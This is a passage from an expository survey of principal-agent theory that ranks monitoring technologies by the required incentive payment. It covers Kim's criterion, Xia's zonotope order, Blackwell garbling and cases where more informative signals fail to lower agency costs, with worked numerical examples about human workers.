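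Even partial knowledge of the agent's utility function makes it possible to rank more pairs of information systems. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné find that the systems produced by different auditing policies are seldom comparable by mean-preserving spread, the relation in Kim's criterion. They show that one can often rank these systems by assuming that the third derivative of the agent's inverse utility function has the same sign everywhere. The inverse utility function gives the money needed to provide each level of utility.

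This derivative is zero for square-root utility and positive for logarithmic utility. When it is never negative, spreading out the evidence of low effort is worth at least as much to the principal as spreading out the evidence of high effort by the same amount. This favors E₂, whose report of left is strong evidence of low effort. If the floor does not bind, E₂ is then cheaper than E₁ for every worker who satisfies the assumption. For a worker with logarithmic utility, whose pay would stay above zero even without the floor, the required payment is about 45% lower under E₂.

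### Contracts as utilities in each outcome

To find how far technologies can be ranked without such assumptions, Xia looks at contracts from the worker's side. Let v list the worker's utility from his pay after each signal. Then Ev lists his expected utility in each outcome, before the signal is known. With E₁, a bonus of 5 for a report of "right" gives a risk-neutral worker an expected utility of 1.5 if the outcome is left and 3.5 if it is right, so Ev = (1.5, 3.5).

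If an action leads to outcomes with probabilities p, the worker's payoff is p·Ev minus the action's cost. Two contracts that give him the same expected utility in every outcome (the same Ev) therefore lead him to the same choice, even if they use different measures. A measure affects his incentives only by determining which combinations of expected utilities the firm can offer. Xia compares measures by these sets of combinations and gets three different orders by placing different limits on v.

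If v can be any vector, the set is the column space of E. One measure's column space contains another's if and only if the first measure can induce every action that the second can, whatever the agent's possible actions, costs and utility function. With two outcomes, any informative measure can produce every combination, so this order distinguishes between informative measures only when there are three or more outcomes.

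Suppose a driver can deliver late at no cost to himself, on time at a cost of 2 or early at a cost of 3. The warehouse wants deliveries on time because it has nowhere to put early ones. Its only measure is a customer rating, which is good with probability 0.2 for a late delivery, 0.5 for one on time and 0.8 for an early one. Whatever the warehouse pays for a good rating, delivering on time instead of late raises the driver's expected utility by the same amount as delivering early instead of on time. He prefers on time to late only if that amount is at least 2, but then he prefers early to on time, because early costs him only 1 more. No contract based on the rating can therefore get him to deliver on time, but one based on a record of the delivery time easily could.

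The column space order usually gives no information about cost. The exception is when the agent is risk-neutral and there are no limits on his pay, in which case the agency cost is zero.

### Adding a floor and a cap

When v cannot be negative, the set of combinations is the conic span of E. One measure's conic span contains another's if and only if the first never requires a higher payment than the second for a risk-neutral agent whose pay cannot be negative. With two outcomes, the signals with the lowest and highest likelihood ratios determine the conic span. These ratios are 0.25 and 4 under E₂, and 0.43 and 2.33 under E₁, so E₂ ranks above E₁ in this order.

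The best contract under E₁ pays 5 for a report of right. A firm with E₂ can produce the same combination of average payments, (1.5, 3.5), by paying 6.67 after right and 1.67 when the measure is silent. But the payment for silence gives the worker no incentive, so the firm can drop it and pay only 2.67 on average. A firm with E₁ cannot copy the resulting combination, (0.67, 2.67), because it would have to pay 4.17 after right and fine the worker 0.83 after left.

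If the firm can pay no more than 6, the payment of 6.67 is too high and E₂ can no longer copy E₁. Xia's last set, the zonotope of E, allows for such a cap. It contains the combinations that the firm can produce when every entry of v is between 0 and 1. A different cap only changes the scale. With two outcomes, the zonotope is a polygon. For E₁ its corners are (0, 0), (0.3, 0.7), (1, 1) and (0.7, 0.3). For E₂ they are (0, 0), (0.1, 0.4), (0.6, 0.9), (1, 1), (0.9, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.1). Neither polygon contains the other.

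Each corner of a zonotope comes from an all-or-nothing contract, which pays the full amount after some signals and nothing after the rest. Since zonotopes are convex, checking the corners is enough to establish containment. One measure's zonotope contains another's if contracts based on the first measure can reproduce every all-or-nothing contract based on the second while keeping payments between zero and the full amount. E₁ fails this test because it would require a fine, and E₂ fails because it would require a payment above the full amount.

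*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) relates these polygons to the Neyman–Pearson lemma and to the Lorenz curves that economists use to describe inequality. The corner (0.3, 0.7), for example, represents a test that indicates "right" in 30% of the cases where that is false and 70% of the cases where it is true. The polygon's upper edge gives the highest rate of correct indications available for each rate of wrong ones.

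### Why a cap and a floor stand in for risk aversion

The zonotope order gives the right cost comparison for a risk-neutral agent whose pay has both a floor and a cap. Xia's main theorem extends this result to every agent whose attitude to risk does not depend on his action. One measure's zonotope contains another's if and only if the required payment under the first measure is never higher than under the second in any such problem, with or without limits on pay.

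Risk aversion limits contracts much as a cap and a floor on pay do. Large bonuses become ineffective because extra money is worth less and less to the agent, and large fines hurt him so much that he will not accept the contract. If an agent's utility rises steadily up to some payment, is almost flat above it and drops very steeply below zero, he behaves almost like a risk-neutral agent whose pay has a cap and a floor. So if the zonotope order fails, the cost comparison also fails for some risk-averse agent.

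The harder part is to show that a larger zonotope lowers the required payment for agents with other utility functions. Let f(s) be the probability of signal s under the target action, and let β_ω be the value to the principal of one more unit of the agent's utility in outcome ω. After signal s, a unit of utility is then worth

k(s) = Σ_ω β_ω E(s | ω)/f(s)

Suppose the principal can give the agent at most one unit after each signal, and each unit costs her α. She gives him the unit when k(s) is above α and nothing when it is below, so her gain after signal s is max{0, k(s) − α}. One zonotope contains another exactly when her average gain is at least as large under the first one's measure for every α and every choice of weights β.

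The average of k is Σ_ω β_ω under any measure. Because these averages are equal, an inequality of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya extends the comparison from the functions max{0, k − α} to all convex functions of k. These include V(k), the maximum of k·u(t) − t, which was central to Kim's criterion. The average of V is therefore at least as high under the measure with the larger zonotope, whatever the weights. So the principal can give the agent any combination of utilities that the other measure allows, at no higher expected cost. Given the same combination, the agent chooses the same action and is just as willing to accept the contract.

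Kim's criterion requires a spread in k only for the weights that turn k into the score. The zonotope order requires it for every set of weights, so it does not need the first-order approach. Blackwell's order is stricter still, because it requires the evidence about all the outcomes to spread out jointly, as a single vector.

| Order | Utility after each signal | What it ranks | E ranks above E′ if |
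|---|---|---|---|
| Column space | Anything | Which actions the principal can induce | E′ = EG for some matrix G |
| Conic span | Zero or more | Required payment for a risk-neutral agent with a zero floor | E′ = EG and G has no negative entries |
| Zonotope | From 0 to 1 | Required payment whenever the agent's attitude to risk does not depend on his action | E can reproduce every all-or-nothing contract under E′ |
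| Blackwell | Not applicable | Usefulness for any decision | E′ = EG, G has no negative entries and its rows sum to one |

The zonotope order ranks every pair of monitoring technologies that Blackwell's order ranks, and in the same way. The conic span order extends the zonotope order in this sense, and the column space order extends the conic span order. Xia also shows that the three new orders rank the principal's profit when she chooses both the action and the contract.

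### A measure that beats both

Xia's third measure, E₃, shows which outcome is more likely and whether the evidence is strong or weak. Half its reports are strong and correct 80% of the time, and the other half are weak and correct 60% of the time. A firm that ignores the difference between strong and weak reports has E₁, since the average accuracy is 70%. A firm that discards the weak reports has E₂. E₁ and E₂ are therefore both garblings of E₃, so E₃ can never cost more than either.

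*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* explains that, when there are two outcomes, any two measures have a unique least informative measure that ranks above both in the zonotope order and a unique most informative measure that ranks below both. The upper measure's polygon is the smallest convex polygon that contains the two original polygons, and the lower measure's polygon is the overlap of those two. For E₁ and E₂, the upper measure is E₃, so any measure guaranteed to be at least as good as both E₁ and E₂ must also be at least as good as E₃. The lower measure is E₀, which gives no information a quarter of the time and is correct 70% of the time otherwise.

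| Worker and limits on pay | E₃ | E₁ | E₂ | E₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral, zero floor | 2.67 | 3.5 | 2.67 | 3.5 |
| Risk neutral, zero floor, cap of 6 | 3 | 3.5 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Utility √t, zero floor, outside option 0 | 15.5 | 17.5 | 17.8 | 23.3 |
| Utility √t, zero floor, outside option 5 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 39.6 | 43 |

In the first row, E₃ saves nothing compared with E₂. The two have the same conic span because their strong reports are equally good evidence, and a risk-neutral worker gets no bonus for a weak report. When the worker has square-root utility and an outside option of zero, the weak reports are useful. The firm pays him 33.7 after a strong report of right and 6.7 after a weak one, instead of a single payment of 44.4.

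### Holmström's open question

Blackwell proved that one experiment is at least as good as another in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. By 1982 it was clear that garbling is sufficient in moral hazard too, but *Moral Hazard in Teams*, as Xia quotes it, called it "still an open question" whether garbling is necessary.

With two outcomes it is, because the zonotope and Blackwell orders then coincide. With three or more, Xia's theorem implies that it is not. The proof uses an example from Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) in which the two orders differ. One measure reveals the outcome with probability one half and otherwise reveals nothing. The other always rules out one of the two outcomes that did not occur, chosen at random. The second is not a garbling of the first, because someone who has to name an outcome that did not occur can always do so with the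 second measure, but has to guess with the first when it reveals nothing.

For paying an agent, however, the first measure is always at least as good. Suppose that a contract based on the second gives him 10 units of utility when the measure has narrowed the outcome down to 1 or 2, 6 units for 1 or 3, and none for 2 or 3. A principal with the first measure can give him 6 units when it is silent and 10, 4 or 0 units when it identifies outcome 1, 2 or 3:

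| Outcome | Ruling out one outcome | Exact half the time | Average under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 or 6 | 10 or 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 or 0 | 4 or 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 or 0 | 0 or 6 | 3 |

The new contract gives the agent the same expected utility in each outcome as the old one, so he chooses the same action. He faces less risk in outcome 2 and the same risk elsewhere, so the new contract costs no more. The same method works for any contract based on the second measure. The principal pays the middle of the three amounts when her measure gives no reading, and adjusts the other payments to keep the averages the same. All the new payments lie between the lowest and highest of the old ones, so they satisfy any floor or cap that the old ones did.

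Xia explains the difference between the zonotope order and Blackwell's order by how a principal uses a signal. After each signal, the principal chooses only one number, the payment, while Blackwell's criterion also covers decisions among many alternatives. The zonotope order is also the right order for decisions between only two alternatives.

The orders also coincide if the better measure has no redundant signals, meaning that no signal's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. In the example, silence is redundant because its probability in each outcome, 0.5, is the sum of the other three signals' probabilities. Independent rows, one for each outcome, are not enough, although Xia states that they are. The better measure in this example has independent rows, and Blackwell's order still does not rank the pair.

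*Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen 2025) studies the same order under the name "linear Blackwell order" and also applies it to moral hazard without the first-order approach. Chen starts from statistical decisions between two alternatives. In his contracting model, the signals depend directly on the agent's action, the agent can randomize among actions, and pay is bounded. In Xia's model, the signals depend on the outcome, the agent can have any set of actions, and pay need not be bounded. Xia also adds the column space and conic span orders.

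In both models, whether the zonotope order is necessary depends on how many kinds of problems the ranking has to cover. Xia proves that it is necessary for the class of problems in which agents can choose any probabilities for the outcomes at a smooth, convex cost, a setting from Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024). If one measure can produce a combination of utilities that the other cannot, Xia constructs a cost function for which the agent takes the target action only if he gets that combination, plus or minus a lump sum. An employer's actual worker may be very different from this agent. If the employer knows that the worker can only vary how hard he works, and knows how his effort changes the chance of each outcome, she may be able to rank two measures even though neither zonotope contains the other.

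## When a more informative signal does not lower the payment

Holmstrom's Proposition 3 states that a better signal lowers the required payment. This is a stronger claim than that a better signal never raises the payment, so it depends more heavily on its assumptions. Four of them matter here: only small changes in effort tempt the agent, pay has room to fall, the principal can write any contract, and effort does not change the agent's attitude to risk. The examples below vary the principal's evidence while holding fixed the actions and the agent's disutility from them.

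### When the tempting deviation is a large one

Chaigneau and colleagues give the example of an academic who is expected at the office but may consider staying home all day, not just leaving a minute early. The example shows why the first-order approach can miss the deviation that matters. Large deviations are especially tempting when effort has increasing returns, because a half-hearted attempt then achieves little.

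Suppose the worker with square-root utility and an outside option of 3 can choose any effort a between 0 and 1. Effort lowers his utility by 2a and produces a good report with probability 0.4 + 0.4a². The employer wants a = 1, and her cheapest contract gives him pay worth 6 units of utility after a good report and 1 after a bad one. His expected utility is 3 − 2a(1 − a), which is 3 if he works fully or not at all, but 2.5 at half effort.

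Suppose that an inspector finds half-finished work with probability 0.1 + a(1 − a), regardless of the report. If the worker cuts his effort from 1 to 0.99, this probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.11, so the inspection is informative in Holmstrom's sense. But the probability is also 0.1 if the worker does nothing, and doing nothing is the only alternative that tempts him. The inspection therefore leaves the agency cost at 4. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Generalized Informativeness Principle*, get the same result by assuming that intermediate effort is so unpleasant that no pay could make up for it.

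Holmstrom excluded such cases by assuming that the agent has a single best action under the best contract, whereas this worker has two. Holmstrom admitted that the assumption seemed very difficult to validate except in specific problems.

Some actions have no natural order, so it is unclear which deviation counts as small. Suppose that a manager can invest in a project his firm understands, slack off while running it, or pursue a pet project. The firm sees a report on the results and his attendance record, and the two are independent:

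| Action | Cost to the manager | Good report | Poor attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound project | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Sound project, slacking | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Pet project | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With the same utility function and outside option as the worker, the manager again gets 6 units after a good report and 1 after a bad one. Slacking would save him 0.2 but lower his expected utility from pay by 0.5, so it does not tempt him. The pet project does tempt him, but it does not affect his attendance, so the firm gains nothing from the attendance record. If slacking saved him 0.6 instead, the record would reduce the agency cost from 5.8 to about 4.

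### Global informativeness

A principal who does not know which deviation will tempt the agent needs evidence about all of them. Chaigneau and colleagues call a signal globally informative if, for every action other than the target, there is some output at which the signal changes the likelihood ratio between that action and the target. The attendance record fails this test because it does not change the likelihood ratio between the pet project and the target at any output.

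If only one deviation tempts the agent, a globally informative signal always lowers the required payment for an action that a flat wage would not induce. If several deviations tempt him, the signal can be worthless. Suppose the cleaner from earlier can skip the kitchen or the bathroom but not both, and skipping either saves him 1 unit of utility. As before, an inspector checks one room at random, and her finding is right with probability 0.8. Knowing which room she visited is informative about both ways of shirking because, for example, a finding that the kitchen is clean is no evidence that he cleaned the bathroom.

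Yet a risk-averse cleaner's pay should not depend on the room. Paying him more for a clean kitchen and less for a clean bathroom would discourage him from skipping the kitchen, but it would make skipping the bathroom more attractive by the same amount. The employer does better by paying the average of the two amounts for either room, which removes the extra risk. Chaigneau and colleagues construct an example with the same symmetry.

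The symmetry has to be exact. Suppose that cleaning both rooms costs the cleaner 2, his outside option is worth 3 and his utility is the square root of his pay. The value of knowing the room then depends on what he saves by skipping each one:

| Saved by skipping the kitchen | Saved by skipping the bathroom | Agency cost, room unknown | Agency cost, room known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
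| 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.15 | 1.80 |

Chaigneau and colleagues prove that such exceptions have measure zero, so an exception would have zero probability if the agent's costs and the probabilities were drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Their proof covers any finite number of actions and outcomes, provided every outcome is possible under every action. The saving need not be large, and it is tiny close to an exception, as in the second row.

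Signals that are not globally informative never raise the payment, but they fail to lower it much more often. Chaigneau and colleagues show that any such signal is worthless for a range of costs and probabilities with positive measure. One cannot relax their condition without knowing more about the agent.

Kim's criterion is less robust, since it compares two technologies only by their evidence about small deviations. If we treat slacking as the small deviation, the attendance record is much better evidence. Its likelihood ratios for slacking are 5 and 0.56, against 1.5 and 0.88 for the report on results. But a firm with only the attendance record could not stop the manager from choosing the pet project. Larmande (2013), in *Limited liability, the first-order approach, and the ranking of information systems*, finds that when the first-order approach is invalid, the principal may be better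 off with the technology that Kim's criterion ranks lower. *Ranking Information Systems without the First-Order Approach* also finds that Kim's criterion is not robust, but that Holmstrom's sufficient-statistic condition is. It finds that Blackwell's criterion becomes necessary again if the signal is a single number and higher values are always stronger evidence of effort.

### When pay cannot fall any further

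An employer who already pays nothing after a bad report cannot pay less after a worse one. Suppose that the supervisor starts to divide bad reports into two kinds:

| Report | Probability if he works | Probability if he shirks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bad: slow | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.33 |
| Bad: careless | 0.05 | 0.4 | 8 |

The new distinction reduces the agency cost from 4 to 1.5 when the worker has square-root utility, an effort cost of 2 and an outside option of 4. The employer can cut his pay sharply for carelessness, which he seldom shows if he works. The distinction does not help the employer with the risk-neutral worker who has no savings and whose effort costs 20. The employer pays him only after a good report, so the required payment is still 40.

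The employer pays such a worker only for the strongest evidence of work. In general, therefore, an extra signal lowers the required payment only if, combined with the existing evidence, it produces a likelihood ratio below the lowest one the employer already has, as Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb showed in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (2014). These failures are not exceptional, since distinguishing the two kinds of bad report would be just as worthless if their probabilities were slightly different.

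Risk aversion does not remove the problem. If the worker has square-root utility and an outside option of zero, the employer still pays nothing after either kind of bad report, and the required payment stays at 20. Chaigneau and colleagues give a similar example and attribute the result to limited liability rather than risk neutrality. But risk aversion makes more signals useful, because the employer then pays for weaker evidence of work as well as the strongest.

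The principal may have limited means too. Suppose that she can pay no more than the output itself, and that higher output is always stronger evidence of work. With a risk-neutral agent, the best contract gives him nothing below some threshold and the entire output above it. An extra signal is then useful only if it changes the likelihood ratio at the threshold, since otherwise there is no reason to move the threshold. A signal can therefore be informative at almost every level of output and still be worthless. For example, there is no point in investigating whether very low output was due to bad luck or neglect, because the agent gets nothing either way, and when output is very high he already gets all of it.

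The floor on pay also makes Kim's criterion stricter than it needs to be. Compare the original report with a tough inspector who passes the worker half the time if he works and only 5% of the time if he shirks:

| | Original report | Tough inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio after a good result | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ratio after a bad result | 3 | 1.9 |
| Required payment, risk neutral, no savings, effort cost 20 | 40 | 22.2 |
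| Required payment, utility √t, effort cost 2, outside option 0 | 20 | 9.9 |
| Agency cost, utility √t, effort cost 2, outside option 3 | 4 | 4.9 |

The inspector provides stronger evidence of work and the report stronger evidence of shirking, so neither set of ratios is a spread of the other and Kim's criterion does not rank them. No general ranking is possible, because the report is cheaper when the worker has a good outside option. But when the outside option is zero and the employer pays only after a good result, the evidence of shirking is irrelevant and the inspector is cheaper whatever the worker's attitude to risk.

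Larmande derives the exact condition for a model with two outcomes. When the floor binds, the comparison depends only on the likelihood ratio after the high outcome and the marginal productivity of effort, which is how much effort raises the chance of that outcome. The likelihood ratio determines the expected reward in units of utility, while the marginal productivity determines how large each reward has to be, and large rewards are expensive when the agent is risk-averse. The inspector is better on both measures. Working raises the chance of a pass by 0.45, compared with 0.4 for a good report. When the floor does not bind, Larmande finds that Kim's criterion is necessary and sufficient in the two-outcome model.

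### When the contract must follow a formula

A firm that can use only certain kinds of contract can lose from better information. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) studies a risk-neutral manager whose pay cannot be negative, cannot fall as measured performance rises, and cannot rise by more than one unit for each unit of performance. If pay could rise faster, the manager would gain by borrowing money to inflate the measure. Under these limits the cheapest contract is a call option, which pays the manager nothing if performance is below the strike price and the whole excess if it is above.

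Suppose that performance averages 100 if he works and 0 if he shirks, with normally distributed noise, and that effort costs him 30. Halving the standard deviation of the noise from 100 to 50 has two effects, which are easiest to see by first holding the strike price fixed:

| | Noise of 100 | Noise of 50, old strike | Noise of 50, new strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike price | 105 | 105 | 81 |
| Expected pay if he works | 37.6 | 17.7 | 31.1 |
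| Expected pay if he shirks | 7.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Gain in pay from working | 30 | 17.4 | 30 |

The direct effect of less noise is to reduce the value of the manager's option, because he gains from very high performance but loses nothing from very low performance. His expected pay falls from 37.6 to 17.7.

But at the old strike price he would no longer work. He needed luck as well as effort to reach 105, and greater precision makes that much luck less likely. To restore his incentive, the firm has to lower the strike price to 81, which cancels about two thirds of the saving. This indirect effect can also help the firm. If the strike price is below 50, halfway between the two averages, luck mainly helps him if he shirks, so greater precision strengthens his incentive to work and lets the firm raise the strike price.

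The indirect effect can cancel most of the direct one. With noise of 100 and a strike price of 200, which is appropriate when effort costs very little, Chaigneau and colleagues calculate that the direct effect of a small gain in precision is about 11 times the total saving. The indirect effect is never larger than the direct one, however, so the required payment cannot rise.

The result changes if the firm can grant only at-the-money options, whose strike price equals expected performance, here 100. Chaigneau and colleagues analyze this case with a limit of one option per manager. With noise of 100, the firm needs to grant 0.95 of an option to make the manager work. With noise of 50, it would need to grant 1.54, which exceeds the limit, so the firm cannot induce work with the more precise measure.

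This does not contradict the result that garbling never lowers the required payment, because the proof of that result relies on a replacement contract that this rule forbids. The noisier measure is a garbling of the more precise one, so the firm could replace the old contract by paying, for each precise reading, the average of what the old contract would pay once the extra noise was added. At a reading of 100, that average is about 33. The resulting schedule rises smoothly and never faster than one for one, so it satisfies the general limits on pay. But the rule requires an at-the-money option, which would pay nothing at 100. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *Does improved information improve incentives?*, warn that a study which assumes a particular form of contract may find that precision is harmful only because the contract is a poor one.

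Their paper also considers a firm that cannot commit to a level of precision. If the firm chooses the precision after the manager has acted, it takes into account only the direct effect, because his effort is already fixed. When the strike price is high, such a firm chooses more precision than it would have committed to in advance if it could.

### When effort changes the agent's attitude to risk

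The garbling proof assumes that effort does not change the agent's attitude to risk. Gjesdal showed that without this assumption, Blackwell's ranking can fail, and random pay is efficient when risk encourages effort enough to outweigh both sides' dislike of risk.

Suppose that a payment of t is worth t to a man if he works, after accounting for his effort, and 2√t if he shirks. His outside option is worth 2, and the employer has no evidence of his effort. A sure payment makes him work only if t is at least 2√t, so she has to pay 4. If she tosses a coin and pays him 4 or nothing, he expects 2 if he works and ½ × 2√4 = 2 if he shirks. He is therefore willing to work for an average payment of 2, which is what she would pay if she could observe his effort. He is risk-neutral if he works, so the gamble is worth as much to him as a sure payment of 2, but it makes shirking less attractive.

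An employer might instead have an inspector who catches one shirker in a hundred and never accuses someone who works. The inspector's reports are slightly informative, so they rank above a coin toss in Blackwell's order. But if the employer must pay a fixed amount for each signal, she must pay (0.99 × 2)², or about 3.92, when she uses the inspector's reports, and only 2 when she bases pay on the coin toss. The more informative signal nearly doubles the required payment, so the principle fails in this case.

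The failure depends on the rule against random pay. If the employer could randomize pay, she could add to a better signal whatever noise a worse one would have contained, so the better signal could not cost her more. An interaction between effort and the value of money is also not enough to cause the failure. Chaigneau and colleagues allow effort to scale the agent's utility from money up or down, as it might if a tired man enjoyed every purchase a tenth less. An uninformative signal remains worthless as long as effort does not change how the agent ranks gambles over pay.

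## When monitoring and production cannot be separated

Ranking technologies by required payment assumes that a signal's only use is to make a given action cheaper to induce. This assumption let Xia separate monitoring from production. But a principal may also use signals to share risk or to make her own decisions, and she may be unable to commit to how she will use them. The agent may be able to influence the signals directly, or may know better than she does which action is best. In these cases, the technology with the lower required payment can be the worse one.

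### Sharing risk as well as paying for effort

A risk-neutral employer cares only about average pay, while a risk-averse one also cares about when she has to pay. Xie gives the example of a client in a medical malpractice case who pays her lawyer partly for his time and partly for the result. If the contract can depend on the outcome, the employer and agent can share the outcome's risk, and other signals matter only for what they add to the outcome's evidence about the agent's action. But Gjesdal gave three reasons why this may be impossible: the outcome may arrive after the agent has been paid, contracting on it may be too expensive, or the available measure may be only an estimate of the real outcome.

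The principal then has to use the same signal for incentives and for risk sharing. Let b be the money value of the outcome and w her utility from what she keeps. The wage equation becomes

(average of w′(b − t(x)) given x) / u′(t(x)) = λ + μ × score

For a risk-averse principal, the numerator depends on what the signal implies about the outcome. When the signal suggests a bad outcome, money is more valuable to her, so she pays the agent less.

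In one of Xie's examples, a success is worth 2 and a failure 1. Success has probability 0.5 if the agent works and 0.2 if he shirks. The principal can have one of two reports. The effort report is good with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.2 if he shirks, whatever the outcome. The outcome report is weak evidence of effort, since it is good with probability 0.5 if the agent works and 0.4 if he shirks. But if he works, it is good with probability 0.8 after a success and 0.2 after a failure.

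| | Effort report | Outcome report |
|---|---|---|
| Required payment | 0.052 | 0.087 |
| Principal's expected utility, risk aversion 0.5 | 0.4999 | 0.4966 |
| Principal's expected utility, risk aversion 1 | 0.7348 | 0.7362 |
| Principal's expected utility, risk aversion 2 | 0.9146 | 0.9186 |

The outcome report costs two thirds more, but a principal whose risk aversion is 1, the same as the agent's, prefers it. She pays him 0.36 after a good report and collects 0.18 from him after a bad one. Good reports usually accompany successes, so the contract also insures her against failure. In another of Xie's examples, the two reports are equally good evidence of effort and require the same payment, but the risk-averse principal prefers the one that tracks the outcome.

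Gjesdal's criterion for this setting is stricter than ordinary garbling. Signal x ranks above signal y if adding noise to x reproduces the probabilities of y for every combination of action and outcome, where the noise depends on neither the action nor the outcome. Xie divides this criterion into two conditions. The incentive condition requires that the noise carry no information about the action once x is known. The risk-sharing condition requires that it carry no information about the outcome once x and the action are known.

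If the first-order approach is valid, Xie shows that the incentive condition can be weaker. Let φ(y | x, a) be the probability that the noise turns x into y. This may now vary with effort, provided that the variation averages out for every y:

Σₓ φₐ(y | x, a) f(x | a) = 0

Near the target action, effort then changes the probability of y only by changing the probabilities of x, which is enough to deter small deviations. The risk-sharing condition does not change.

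Xie's criterion is still stricter than Kim's, which treats two values of y with the same score as one signal. But a risk-averse principal may want to pay differently for them because they suggest different outcomes.

The informativeness principle also changes. Under the first-order approach, an extra signal benefits some risk-averse principal if and only if it adds information about the action or the outcome. A signal can therefore belong in the contract even if it adds no information about the action.

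### When the employer acts on what she learns

An employer who learns that a project is in trouble may step in to save it, which can help the project but weaken the worker's incentives. Arya, Glover and Sivaramakrishnan (1997), in *The Interaction between Decision and Control Problems and the Value of Information*, study this problem as double moral hazard, in which the principal also takes an action that the contract cannot specify. More information is strictly better for the principal if she only has to motivate the agent or only has to choose her own action. When she has to do both, less information can be more profitable, even though the information is public and contractible.

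For example, suppose a project is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the worker chooses his effort before anyone knows which. An easy project always succeeds. A hard one succeeds with probability 0.9 if he works and never if he shirks. Success is worth 1,000 to the employer. Working costs the worker 20, and he is risk neutral and has no savings.

Before the result is known, the employer can bring in a specialist for 75. On a hard project, the specialist raises the chance of success from 0.9 to 1 if the worker worked, and from 0 to 0.8 if he shirked. The contract can't depend on whether the employer brings in the specialist.

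If the employer never learns how hard the project is, she leaves the specialist out, because the 75 spent on the specialist would be wasted half the time. Success then has probability 0.95 if the worker works and 0.5 if he shirks. A bonus of 44.4 for success is enough to make him work, and it costs her 42.2 on average.

Now suppose a public report reveals the project's difficulty before she decides whether to use the specialist. If no specialist were available, the report would lower the required payment to 20, because she could reward only success on hard projects, which a shirker never achieves. If the worker could be relied on to work, the report would let her use the specialist only on hard projects, for an average gain of 12.5.

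The two uses conflict. Once she knows the project is hard and believes the worker has worked, she wants to hire the specialist. But with the specialist, a shirker succeeds on a hard project with probability 0.8, so success is much weaker evidence of work. The bonus therefore has to be 200, which costs 100 on average. She could instead promise the worker a bonus for success so large that the specialist is no longer worth hiring, but that bonus would have to be 250.

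| | Required payment | Average cost of specialist | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 42.2 | 0 | 907.8 |
| Report, specialist on hard projects | 100 | 37.5 | 862.5 |
| Report, bonus high enough to rule out the specialist | 112.5 | 0 | 837.5 |
| Report, employer can commit not to use the specialist | 20 | 0 | 930 |

If she gives up on inducing work and relies on the specialist for hard projects, she also makes 862.5. She therefore does best without the report, unless she can commit not to use the specialist. In this sense, less information substitutes for commitment in the model of Arya and colleagues. *Commitment Issues in Budgeting* (1997), by the same three authors, examines a principal with similarly limited powers, who can commit to which information she tracks but not to how she uses it.

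Arya and colleagues also give conditions under which more information is better. One is that the two sides' actions are complements in their effect on the joint performance measure. If the specialist in the example can only improve work that the worker has done, a shirker still fails every hard project. The required payment with the report is then 20, the specialist adds 12.5 on average, and profit rises to 942.5.

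### Signals that only the principal sees

The employer in the last example could make pay depend on the report. But if no one else sees the evidence, pay can depend only on what she says she saw. Zhu (2019), in *Better Monitoring . . .Worse Productivity?*, finds that better monitoring can then reduce both effort and total surplus.

In Zhu's model, an employer monitors a worker privately in every period of a long relationship. A bonus for excellent work would fail, because the employer could save money by denying that she had seen any. She reports honestly only if every report leaves her equally well off, so a penalty has to hurt the worker without benefiting her. Under the best contract, she pays a fixed wage and gives him a pass or a fail in each period. If he fails, she dismisses him with a fixed probability. Dismissal destroys value, since the relationship produces a surplus even if he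 makes no effort.

Zhu first explains the cost of such penalties in a model with two effort levels. Suppose that a worker fails with probability q₁ if he works and q₀ if he shirks, and that shirking saves him c. The penalty has to be c/(q₀ − q₁), so the value destroyed on average when he works is

q₁c/(q₀ − q₁) = c/(q₀/q₁ − 1)

Zhu calls q₀ − q₁ the incentive power of the information, and it determines how large the penalty has to be. Statistical power is 1 − q₁, the probability that someone who works passes. The average loss depends on the ratio q₀/q₁, so information with high incentive power can still be very wasteful if people who work often fail.

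The employer would like to promise to fail the worker only on strong evidence, but Zhu argues that the employer cannot make this promise credible. Once the worker has acted, she is indifferent between reports, so she can choose any reporting rule at the start of each period. She prefers the rule that extracts the most effort, which fails the worker for every signal that becomes even slightly less likely as he works harder.

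Suppose that an alarm goes off with probability 0.01 if he works and 0.11 if he shirks. The employer then adds an activity log, which shows a quiet hour with probability 0.45 if he works and 0.55 if he shirks, independently of the alarm. A quiet hour without an alarm is still slightly more likely if he shirked, so she fails him for either:

| | Alarm only | Alarm and log |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failing if he works | 0.01 | 0.46 |
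| Probability of failing if he shirks | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Penalty needed if effort costs 1 | 10 | 6.9 |
| Average value destroyed if he works | 0.1 | 3.2 |

If work produces 4, its surplus before penalties is 3. With the alarm alone, penalties reduce this surplus only slightly. With both the alarm and the log, the losses from the penalties needed to induce work exceed the surplus, so the two sides do better with a contract that has no penalty and induces no effort.

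Zhu proves that almost any monitoring technology has a strictly more informative version that produces less surplus. The most extreme case starts with a rare event, such as an accident, that effort makes less likely. In a short period of length Δ, the event occurs with probability (1 − a)λΔ, where a is effort and λ is the accident rate without effort. Zhu then adds a measure that moves up with probability ½ + a√Δ/2 and down otherwise. When Δ is small, this measure approximates a continuous random motion.

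More effort lowers the chance of an accident at a rate of λΔ, and the chance of a downward move in the new measure at a rate of √Δ/2. With λ = 1 and Δ = 0.0001, these rates are 0.0001 and 0.005, so the new measure has fifty times the incentive power and the employer will not ignore it. But the measure moves down about half the time however hard the worker tries. As Δ goes to zero, the only way to avoid constantly failing the worker without justification is to attach no penalty to failing. The worker then gets a flat wage and stops working, although incentives based on accidents alone could have supported high effort.

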